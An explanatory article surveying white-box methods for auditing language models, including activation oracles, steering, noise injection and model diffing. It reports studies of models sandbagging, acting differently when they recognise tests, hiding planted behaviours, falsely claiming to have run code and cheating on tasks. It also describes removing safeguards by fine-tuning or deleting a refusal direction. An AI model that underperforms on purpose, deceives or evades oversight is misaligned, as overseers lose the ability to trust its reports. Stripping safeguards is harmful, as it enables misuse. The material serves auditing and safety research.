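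The oracles can sometimes recover information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on 20 versions of Gemma 2, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, which used the logit lens. It was trained without any activations from fine-tuned models, so a developer may be able to use a public oracle on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on, without training a new one. But most of the oracle's answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

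### Answers guessed from context

The answer "A spider" would be weak evidence that the oracle had detected an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. The oracle is itself a language model, so it could reconstruct the words "the animal that spins webs" from the activations and work out the answer from them. Researchers call this text inversion, and it is a particular risk because more than half of the training examples train the oracle to reconstruct nearby text.

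In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) designed tests in which text inversion could not help. They gave Qwen3-32B either a complete problem or one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. From its reasoning they took phrases that fitted both cases, like "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations for those phrases. The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same classification in both cases, and it never correctly identified the missing fact.

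The oracle also did badly when asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept giving the same numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the true answer was −8369. About half of its answers to questions about the model's reasoning were too vague to be useful.

The oracle can also appear to succeed by drawing on its own knowledge. Qwen models avoid some topics that are politically sensitive in China, and Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what the model was hiding. Its answers were informative, but on some topics it revealed more when it received no activations. It had inherited the facts from Qwen, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference paper on the same work, recommends always repeating a query without activations. A developer should also ask an ordinary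 copy of the model the same question about the original text. If either check produces the same answer, the oracle's success may not depend on the activations.

The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When Jakkli and colleagues slightly steered the model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the model's text still looked normal.

### Improvements and remaining risks

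*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes much of the poor performance to how researchers score the answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. On one sycophancy test, an oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but comparing its logits for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This is only a partial answer, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC on their own sycophancy test and found just 0.60.

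Bauer and colleagues also improved the oracle's training. Their most effective change was to split a model's written reasoning in two and train the oracle to answer questions about the second part from the activations of the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. This and some smaller changes raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still describe the gains in ability as marginal and report frequent hallucinations. They think oracles are best for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its mind, and may become more valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

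A simple precaution is to ask an oracle the same question several times and keep only consistent answers. On the secret-word task, one of Bauer and colleagues' oracles was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, a developer would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. This filter can't remove errors that an oracle makes every time, like the repeated numbers in the arithmetic test.

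An oracle may also share the flaw that the developer is looking for. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* reports that oracles made from models that already had an unwanted behaviour rarely identified it. This is less of a problem for developers checking their own fine-tuning, because they can make the oracle from the original model. But if the flaw was already in the downloaded weights, there may be no clean version to start from. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to put it into words. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

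*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. This provides a built-in check, because if the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the relevant information. Lin and Chanin host public versions for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each for a single layer, and warn that the descriptions can include false statements. A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, since one invented detail in a mostly accurate description may barely change the rebuilt activation.

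## Changing activations to test what a model's answers depend on

A probe or an activation oracle can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a developer can change the activations while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. One way to do this is steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction. A cruder method adds random noise to the whole model, which sometimes exposes a hidden ability.

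### Making and applying a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. The simplest way to make one is to take the difference of means, as for probes. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues made useful vectors from a single pair of words. They subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added the result to its activations on other prompts, the model wrote more affectionate text.

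To apply a vector, the software adds a multiple of it at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αc

Here h is the original activation and α is the steering strength. Heidari and colleagues scale c to the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so an α of 0.1 moves an activation by a tenth of that length. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. Testers usually try several values, because too small an α has no effect and too large an α makes the model write nonsense.

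A tester can also remove a concept by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the vector:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1. Adding a concept tests whether the model responds to it, and removing it tests whether the model needs it. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues did both with a direction for refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

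### Why an intervention supports a causal claim

Suppose a probe finds an applicant's gender in the activations of a model that assesses loan applications. The model may use gender in its decision, or it may ignore gender and use income, which differs between the men and women in the data. A developer who only reads activations can't tell which. With steering, the developer keeps the application the same and changes only the activations, so if the decision changes, the intervention caused it.

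Showing that gender was the cause is harder. Any change of the same size to the activations might have changed the decision, which a tester can check by steering with random vectors of the same length. The gender vector might also encode a related concept, such as occupation, and random vectors can't rule that out.

### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use steering to audit language models for bias. They measure in four steps how much a model's decision depends on gender or race.

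The method first makes the vector from a set of texts. For gender, these are sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes, and for race, they are sentences in African American and mainstream white American dialects. The method uses the model's own output probabilities, instead of human labels, to score how strongly each text suggests one end of the concept over the other. It then subtracts the average activation of neutral texts, h₀, from each text's activation and weights the result by the text's score.

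Second, they take test prompts with any explicit mention of gender or race removed or set to "unknown", and remove what remains of the concept from the activations. For each token, they compute

ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

which is how far the activation already lies from neutral along the vector. Third, they subtract this and add a chosen amount of the concept:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

The coefficient λ runs from −1 (masculine, or white) to 1 (feminine, or Black) in steps of 0.2. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, the gender direction v̂ is (1, 0), the neutral average is (1, 2), and one applicant's activation is (4, 7). Then ρ is 3, and subtracting it from the first number gives (1, 7). If v has a length of 2, setting λ to 1 gives (3, 7) and setting it to −1 gives (−1, 7). The second number, which might represent the applicant's credit history, stays the same.

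The length of v determines how extreme λ = 1 is. Cyberey and colleagues set this length using the texts from which they chose the vector. If strongly feminine and strongly masculine texts have projections of 6 and −6 and scores of 0.8 and −0.8, the length is 12/1.6, or 7.5. Setting λ to 0.8 then gives a projection of 6, the same as for a strongly feminine text.

Finally, they fit a straight line to the outputs at all values of λ. Its slope is the sensitivity score, an estimate of the directional derivative

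S = ∇f(h) · v

where f is the part of the model after the steered layer. If a model should ignore a concept, the score should lie between −ε and ε for some small threshold ε. If it should use the concept, as an admissions model should use grades, the score should be larger than the threshold. A straight line can miss some kinds of dependence. If a model rejects more applicants at both ends of the scale than in the middle, the slope can be zero even though the model responds to gender.

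Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that treating gender and race as single lines between two ends grossly oversimplifies both.

### Four simulated decisions

The audit covered three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three specialised ones: Saul-7B for law, Fin-Llama3 for finance and Med-Llama3 for medicine. None of the tasks involved real decisions.

| Task | What the model receives | What Cyberey and colleagues measure |
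|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | One sentence spoken by a defendant, in one of two dialects, as the only evidence | How often the model convicts, and how often it chooses death over life imprisonment |
| Credit scoring | One of 1,000 profiles of German bank customers, with 20 variables | The probability of "bad" credit risk |
| University admission | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name | The probability of admission |
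| Medical diagnosis | A multiple-choice question from a medical exam, with the patient's gender or ethnicity changed | The probability of the right answer |

For comparison, they ran an ordinary behavioural test that changes the gender, name or dialect in the prompt and measures the difference between the groups. On admission and diagnosis, most models showed differences of less than 1 point with either method. This is some evidence that steering does not find bias everywhere.

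On the other two tasks, steering often gave much larger scores. In credit scoring, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of "bad" differed by less than 1 point between men and women when the prompt stated their gender, but its steering score was about 5 points, with men at a disadvantage. In the criminal trials, Saul-7B's conviction rate differed by about 2.5 points between dialects, but its steering score was about 20 points. For sentences in both dialects, the conviction rate rose as the activations moved towards the Black end.

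The two kinds of score are on different scales. The behavioural score is the whole gap between two groups, while the steering score is the change per unit of λ. If the relation is a straight line, Llama's probability of "bad" changes by about 10 points, twice the steering score, as λ goes from −1 to 1. Whether this can fairly be compared with the behavioural gap of under 1 point depends on how far real applicants lie from neutral, so the larger number alone does not prove that prompting missed most of the bias.

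### How stable the scores are

Cyberey and colleagues repeated the trial task with a second version of each method. The new behavioural test stated the defendant's race in the prompt instead of implying it through dialect. The new steering vector came from texts people wrote about their own racial identity or while imagining a different one. The table shows differences in conviction rates in percentage points, and a positive number means Black defendants were convicted more often.

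| Model | Prompting, dialect | Prompting, race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The two behavioural tests give very different results, with opposite signs for Saul-7B. For the death penalty, the signs are opposite in all four models. Cyberey and colleagues think this is probably because the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in its label. The two steering vectors agree in sign throughout the trial task, and also closely in size for the three general models.

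Saul-7B is the exception. Its score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second vector. Cyberey and colleagues think this is probably because the two vectors came from different layers and were scaled differently. With a threshold of 10 points, a developer would reject the model using one vector and accept it using the other. The paper defines the threshold ε but does not recommend a value.

Two vectors can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In the three general models, both behavioural tests found fewer convictions for Black defendants, while steering found more. This may be because a model trained to avoid racial bias overcorrects when it recognises a defendant's race. A developer who deployed one of these models could see the opposite of what the steering score suggests.

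The signs of the scores were less consistent on admissions. Llama's race score was −0.15 with one vector and 0.25 with the other, though both are close to zero.

### Whether the bias appears in ordinary prompts

To check whether steering had found real bias, Cyberey and colleagues returned to credit scoring and gave applicants first names without stating their gender. They used US birth records to calculate what share of the babies with each name were girls. If the models depend on gender, as the steering results suggested, more strongly gendered names should produce larger differences. The table shows the difference in the probability of "bad" credit, in points. A negative number means that women do better.

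| Model | Gender stated | Names over 90% female or male | Names only for girls or only for boys | Steering, two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 and −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 and −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.03 | −0.91 | −1.17 and −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 and −2.15 |

(Another table in the paper swaps Qwen's −1.30 and −1.78.)

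The Fin-Llama3 result is the best evidence for steering. Stating the gender suggested a bias against women, but steering and names both suggested a bias against men. The names' positions along the steering vector correlated with the share of girls among people with each name (coefficients from 0.70 to 0.82), so the vector tracks gender.

The agreement in size is less convincing. For Llama, the difference more than triples from names that are over 90% female or male to names given to only one sex. A name that is 95% female already suggests a woman quite clearly, so gender alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase. Names in the strictest group may also differ in how common they are or in the ethnic background they suggest. For Qwen, the difference does not grow.

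The check also covered only gender in credit scoring. The largest steering score, for race in Saul-7B, was not confirmed in a comparable way. Since the confirming evidence came from prompts, a developer could have found the bias in Llama by testing names, without access to the model's internals. Steering was still useful because it suggested that the first set of prompts was too weak.

Another concern is that steering might damage other information in the activations. Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the model's output came from each of the other variables, using a statistic called the first-order Sobol' index:

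Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

In Llama, for example, credit history accounted for 0.33 of the variation without gender information and 0.34 under steering. Steering changed the indices of the five most important variables in each model by at most 0.01, while adding names to the prompt changed some by up to 0.07. Steering caused somewhat larger changes on admissions, where the index for grades in Ministral fell from 0.63 to as low as 0.58.

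This is good evidence that steering did not generally disrupt the model, but weaker evidence that the vector contains only gender. If the vector also made every applicant seem slightly richer, the model would rate everyone as a better risk, but credit history and employment could still explain the same share of the differences between applicants. Cyberey and colleagues also don't report a control with random vectors.

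### Whether steered activations occur in use

A model might respond strongly to activations that no real prompt produces. Steering adds the same amount of a concept at every token, including those for "savings account" or "number of dependents". In a real application, the gender signal probably varies from token to token. The scale also comes from texts full of gender stereotypes, which are unlike loan applications. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that these texts may not represent the inputs in an audit.

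A developer can partly check this by running real applications through the model and recording how far each lies from neutral along the vector. Suppose nearly all fall between λ = −0.2 and λ = 0.2. With Llama's slope of about 5 points per unit, gender would change the probability of "bad" by at most about 2 points rather than 10. Reporting the slope over the range that occurs in the developer's product would make the score much easier to interpret.

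Even then, a steered activation can be unusual in other respects. The method assumes that a concept lies along one direction, but Cyberey and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others, who found features that need several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in some models, so pushing along a straight line from Monday towards Thursday would pass through points that represent no day.

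A steering score is therefore better evidence that a model can respond to a concept than of how much the concept affects the model's users. A high score is a good reason to write stronger behavioural tests, but it is not an estimate of how many people the model will treat unfairly.

### Random noise as a test for sandbagging

Noise injection, unlike steering, doesn't require the developer to know which concept to change. The developer adds small random numbers to the model's weights, which disturbs all its activations, and then reruns a test. Noise normally lowers a model's score or leaves it about the same. If the score clearly rises, the model may have been sandbagging, because the noise may have disrupted whatever was suppressing its performance before damaging the ability itself.

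Cameron Tice and colleagues introduced the test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024). They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and used only five random draws. Models told to underperform did consistently better with some level of noise. A single noisy trial of these models usually produced a larger improvement than any seen when the same model was trying its best (61% of trials for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 100% for a fine-tuned Mistral model).

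They also tested two password-locked models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Noise raised these models' scores only when the password was missing. This comparison is useful because the weights are the same and only the prompt differs.

A developer who applies the test to a downloaded model has only one version and doesn't know whether it is honest, whereas Tice and colleagues could compare each sandbagging model with an honest version. They found no scaling factor that worked across models and benchmarks, so the developer has to search for the right noise level each time. If the developer tries 100 levels with several draws, some noisy copies will probably beat the original by luck. In Kaya's random copies of Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks shifted by as much as 7 points in either direction, which shows how much a single draw can matter. It is safer to choose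 the noise level on one half of the questions and measure the improvement on the other half.

A rise in score can also come from guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. If a model deliberately avoids the right answers and scores 5%, noise strong enough to make it guess would raise its score to 25% without recovering any ability. The original 5% would already be suspicious, since a model has to know many of the right answers to avoid them so consistently. Only a score well above 25% would suggest that the noise had restored the hidden ability, and even then the true ability could be higher.

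In 2025, Fabien Roger added noise to activations instead of weights and found that this sometimes, but not reliably, exposed information or abilities that models were hiding. A score that stays flat or falls under noise is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest.

Noise injection does not appear to be a standard check at the leading companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes its check for sandbagging as a lightweight black-box audit. A grader model read 800 transcripts from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. Such a review can find a model that discusses underperforming, but it could easily miss one that gives plausible wrong answers without discussing it.

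### Steering a model away from evaluation awareness

Probes can partly distinguish tests from ordinary use, even in models that never mention being tested. Developers can also use steering during a safety test to weaken the model's recognition that it is being tested, then measure whether it behaves worse. If it does, the test results without steering may be too favourable.

Anthropic has inhibited the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in several Claude models. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's report on that model, which found that the intervention modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other tests. For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* describes small but consistent rises in both deception and cooperation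 with misuse. In Opus 4.7, deception rose more than in earlier models.

Anthropic suggests that suspicion of a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse, so these models may not be behaving better because they think someone is watching. A request for help with an implausible crime looks both harmful and artificial. If steering removes the sense that something is odd, the model may comply more. But a real criminal's request would seem just as odd to the unsteered model, so the test would exaggerate the risk in deployment.

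thezvi remarks that this explanation should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to measure the same representations on real attempts at misuse. If they are as active there as in the tests, the second explanation becomes more likely. If they are active only in tests, the results are more worrying.

Steering may also leave some of the model's awareness of being tested intact. In Opus 4.6, it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on unexpressed awareness. The measured change in behaviour may therefore be smaller than it would be if the awareness were gone.

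More recent reports put more emphasis on reading activations. In September 2026, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to translate Mythos 5.1's activations into words, and the report's section on white-box analysis gives no steering result. According to the readouts, in some transcripts the model treated a conversation as a test without saying so, and behaved well. In others it apparently recognised a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Most of these transcripts came from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, and the activations came from an early version of the model, so the results don't show how common either pattern is.

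Such readouts tied awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Steering could measure, at least roughly, the direction and size of the effect on behaviour, which cheema found missing from these figures.

A prompt can instead strengthen a model's belief that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task designed to tempt a model to cheat and added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This reduced the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, from 34% of attempts to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task. The added sentence may also work as a hint to behave well, whatever the model believes.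 Still, anyone can run this test on a closed model to measure the direction and size of the effect.

Developers with an open-weight model can use steering and include controls that Anthropic's published summaries don't describe. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along the direction that separates tests from deployment. This had two main effects:

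- The model became worse at telling tests from ordinary use, with a fall of 0.123 in AUROC. Random vectors changed it by only 0.009.
- Attacks that try to get harmful answers succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often on 200 requests. With random vectors, they succeeded 2.5 points less often.

The comparison with random vectors makes it unlikely that the real vector worked just by disturbing the model. However, successful attacks rose by only 15 out of 200 requests, and the study found modest losses of accuracy on general tests. A developer should therefore measure the model's ordinary ability at the same steering strength. If the model has become less capable overall, some of its harmful answers may be mistakes rather than behaviour that had been suppressed.

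A model could also learn to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts not used in the training, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. The models were better at detecting vectors that resembled those used in training. Detection didn't help them resist steering, and on a set of factual questions they became 4 to 25 points more susceptible to it. Because these models were trained for the task, the results don't show that ordinary models can detect steering. But a developer who suppresses a model's evaluation awareness can't assume that the model will treat the situation as normal, since it may detect the suppression.

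## Further training and comparison of weights as tests

Steering changes a model only while it runs, but a developer can also train a copy a little further and test the result. If training on a few examples brings out an ability that no prompt did, the model probably had it already. If it undoes a safeguard, the safeguard was weak. Developers can also compare the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the model it came from to find out what the fine-tuning added.

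### Training as a test for hidden ability

Much of the evidence comes from password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), a model learned to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt began and ended with a password, and a weak model's answers otherwise. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model learned to give strong answers only for the right one. A small amount of fine-tuning then recovered the strong answers without the password.

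*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering such abilities. Fine-tuning worked best, putting examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and steering was ineffective. In an auditing game about sandbagging, training on a single demonstration could be enough to recover them.

Fine-tuning probably works so well because testers don't have to guess the right input. Gradients show which weight changes make a correct answer more likely, and if the model already computes that answer internally, a tiny change may be enough to make the model output it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

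The drawback is that each ability needs its own training run. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a more convenient alternative, prompting a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse requests. A company can use the same model to test many abilities.

### Low-rank adapters and the cost of a run

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so testers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method Karvonen and colleagues used to make activation oracles. It trains only a correction to each original matrix W:

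W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix, where r is a small number such as 16. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, its adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. The developer can restore the original model after the test by removing the adapter.

A small run takes little time or money. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made 993 short runs on 8-billion-parameter models, averaging 18 minutes each on one high-end GPU. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

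### Model tampering evaluations

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether tampering with a model's weights or activations can predict or bound what attackers will later achieve with prompts. They used eight unlearning methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose biology knowledge that could help someone do harm. They took eight checkpoints from each method and added one already published model, for a total of 65 models.

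They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five used prompts, most of them found by automated search. The other six perturbed activations, pruned weights or fine-tuned the model. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, for the original model and four of the methods. The last column is a general measure of conversation quality.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
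|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A tester who used only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The most resistant model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance has little practical use.

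The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then tried a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning therefore gave a good but imperfect upper estimate of what prompts could achieve.

Other kinds of tampering better predicted which models were most vulnerable to prompt attacks. The success of perturbing activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text correlated with the success of the five prompt attacks. For AISI's attack, the correlations were weaker and persisted only for pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. When Che and colleagues used four other attacks to predict the success of the worst-case prompt attack, allowing the four to include tampering attacks modestly raised the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.83.

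All 65 models came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and 64 of them were checkpoints from just eight training runs, so they provide weaker evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Che and colleagues also tested nine chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

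### Later tests of safeguards

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, extended this work to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than 10% of its original value. The limit mattered because the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on the exam and would have been of little use to an attacker.

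Every model could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, including five with published defences against tampering or jailbreaks. The researchers then applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable. Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful, and one cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07.

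Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score rose to 0.35 after such fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful of 40 settings in both cases, so fine-tuning for a typical product would probably do less damage. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model for any purpose should retest its refusals.

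Developers can't assume that a model's makers have tested it with adversarial fine-tuning. As of March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose makers had reported doing this beforehand.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how much dangerous ability a model's safeguards hold back. They multiply two rates:

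effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The toolkit measures accuracy with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, so even a model that would have refused to answer gets an accuracy score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The toolkit multiplies accuracy by compliance, and the safety gap is the difference in this product between the released model and a copy without its safeguards.

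The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The safeguards were removed either by fine-tuning or by deleting the refusal-linked direction from the weights.

The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% for most of the released models to as much as 95%. With safeguards, the product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the released model already complied more often. Without safeguards, the product grew with model size; at 90% compliance, it would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Tests of the released models alone would have missed most of this growth. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

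Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Deleting the refusal direction had almost no effect on quality. The toolkit can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a compressed copy of the 405-billion-parameter model separately, and did not try deleting its refusal direction.

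The product is only a rough estimate. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Guessing also inflates it, since a model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25. After a standard correction for guessing, 55% and 85% accuracy become 40% and 80%, which widens the measured gap in knowledge between the smallest and largest models from 30 to 40 percentage points.

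### Whether training uncovers an ability or teaches it

The main difficulty with all these tests is that training can also teach. A model that passes a chemistry exam only after fine-tuning may have been hiding its knowledge, or it may have learned some chemistry from the examples. Developers can use several controls to tell these apart:

- Use few examples, and test on questions whose answers don't appear in them. A hundred examples can show a model what is expected, but are unlikely to teach it a whole subject.
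- Train a reference model in the same way. Even an honest model may gain a little by learning the answer format, so only a clearly larger gain is suspicious.
- Train on a different task. If unrelated text also restores the ability, the examples cannot have taught it.

These controls support the unlearning results fairly well. The best tampering attack raised the original Llama model's accuracy by only one point, so the training texts apparently taught it little. A better reference would be a model that never had the knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material can resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, compared with 16 or fewer for the unlearned models.

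Kane and colleagues built a test for hidden behaviour around such controls. They train a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a random share p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it with fewer weights than one that doesn't. They measure

R = (score after training a share p) / (score after training all of them)

If the limited copy scores 60 for the behaviour and the fully trained one 80, R is 0.75.

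Kane and colleagues first made five models from Qwen3-8B, each with a bad habit, such as leaving out warnings, that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish these models from controls without the habits. When they trained 5% of the weights, every model with a habit showed it more strongly than its control. The difference shrank when they trained too few weights for either model to learn anything, or so many that both did.

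The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly with a smaller share of the weights than two other models needed. The necessary share was 15–25% in one experiment and 5% in another, so a tester should try several values. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sometimes falsely claims to have run code. At 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. This comparison is less convincing, because safety training may make outbursts and drug recommendations harder to learn whether or not the model has a hidden tendency towards them.

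A developer can use this test only for a behaviour they already suspect, and a positive result does not show what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the test gives false alarms or misses the behaviour.

### Subtracting the base model's weights

The makers of a fine-tuned model may have added something that a tester would never think to look for. Model diffing searches for such additions by comparing the model with its base, the model before fine-tuning. Anthropic likens this to the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

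One way is to subtract the base model's weights, matrix by matrix, and apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the difference:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term adds a direction u to the matrix's output when the input contains a pattern v, and σ is the strength of the effect. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Suppose the difference has the rows (3, 4) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its strongest term, with σ = 5, has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). The other term, with σ = 1, has the rows (0, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Keeping only the strongest term preserves most of the change.

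*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, uses this method to expose planted behaviours. It tests the method on AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as opposition to AI regulation. Further training taught the models not to confess. The hope is that the leading term contains the behaviour and the weaker terms contain the concealment, so that adding only the leading term to the base model would produce a version that confesses.

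A longer account, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, gives the procedure. The researchers ask the truncated model 15 general questions about any unusual habits. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if at least one is right. This worked 85–98% of the time for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the success rate was 18–38%, no better than the roughly 40% from ordinary prompting.

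Much of this difference may come from how well the models could describe their own habits before they were trained against confession. At that point, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and the others only 10.5%. Removing the concealment can't make a model describe a habit that it couldn't describe before that training.

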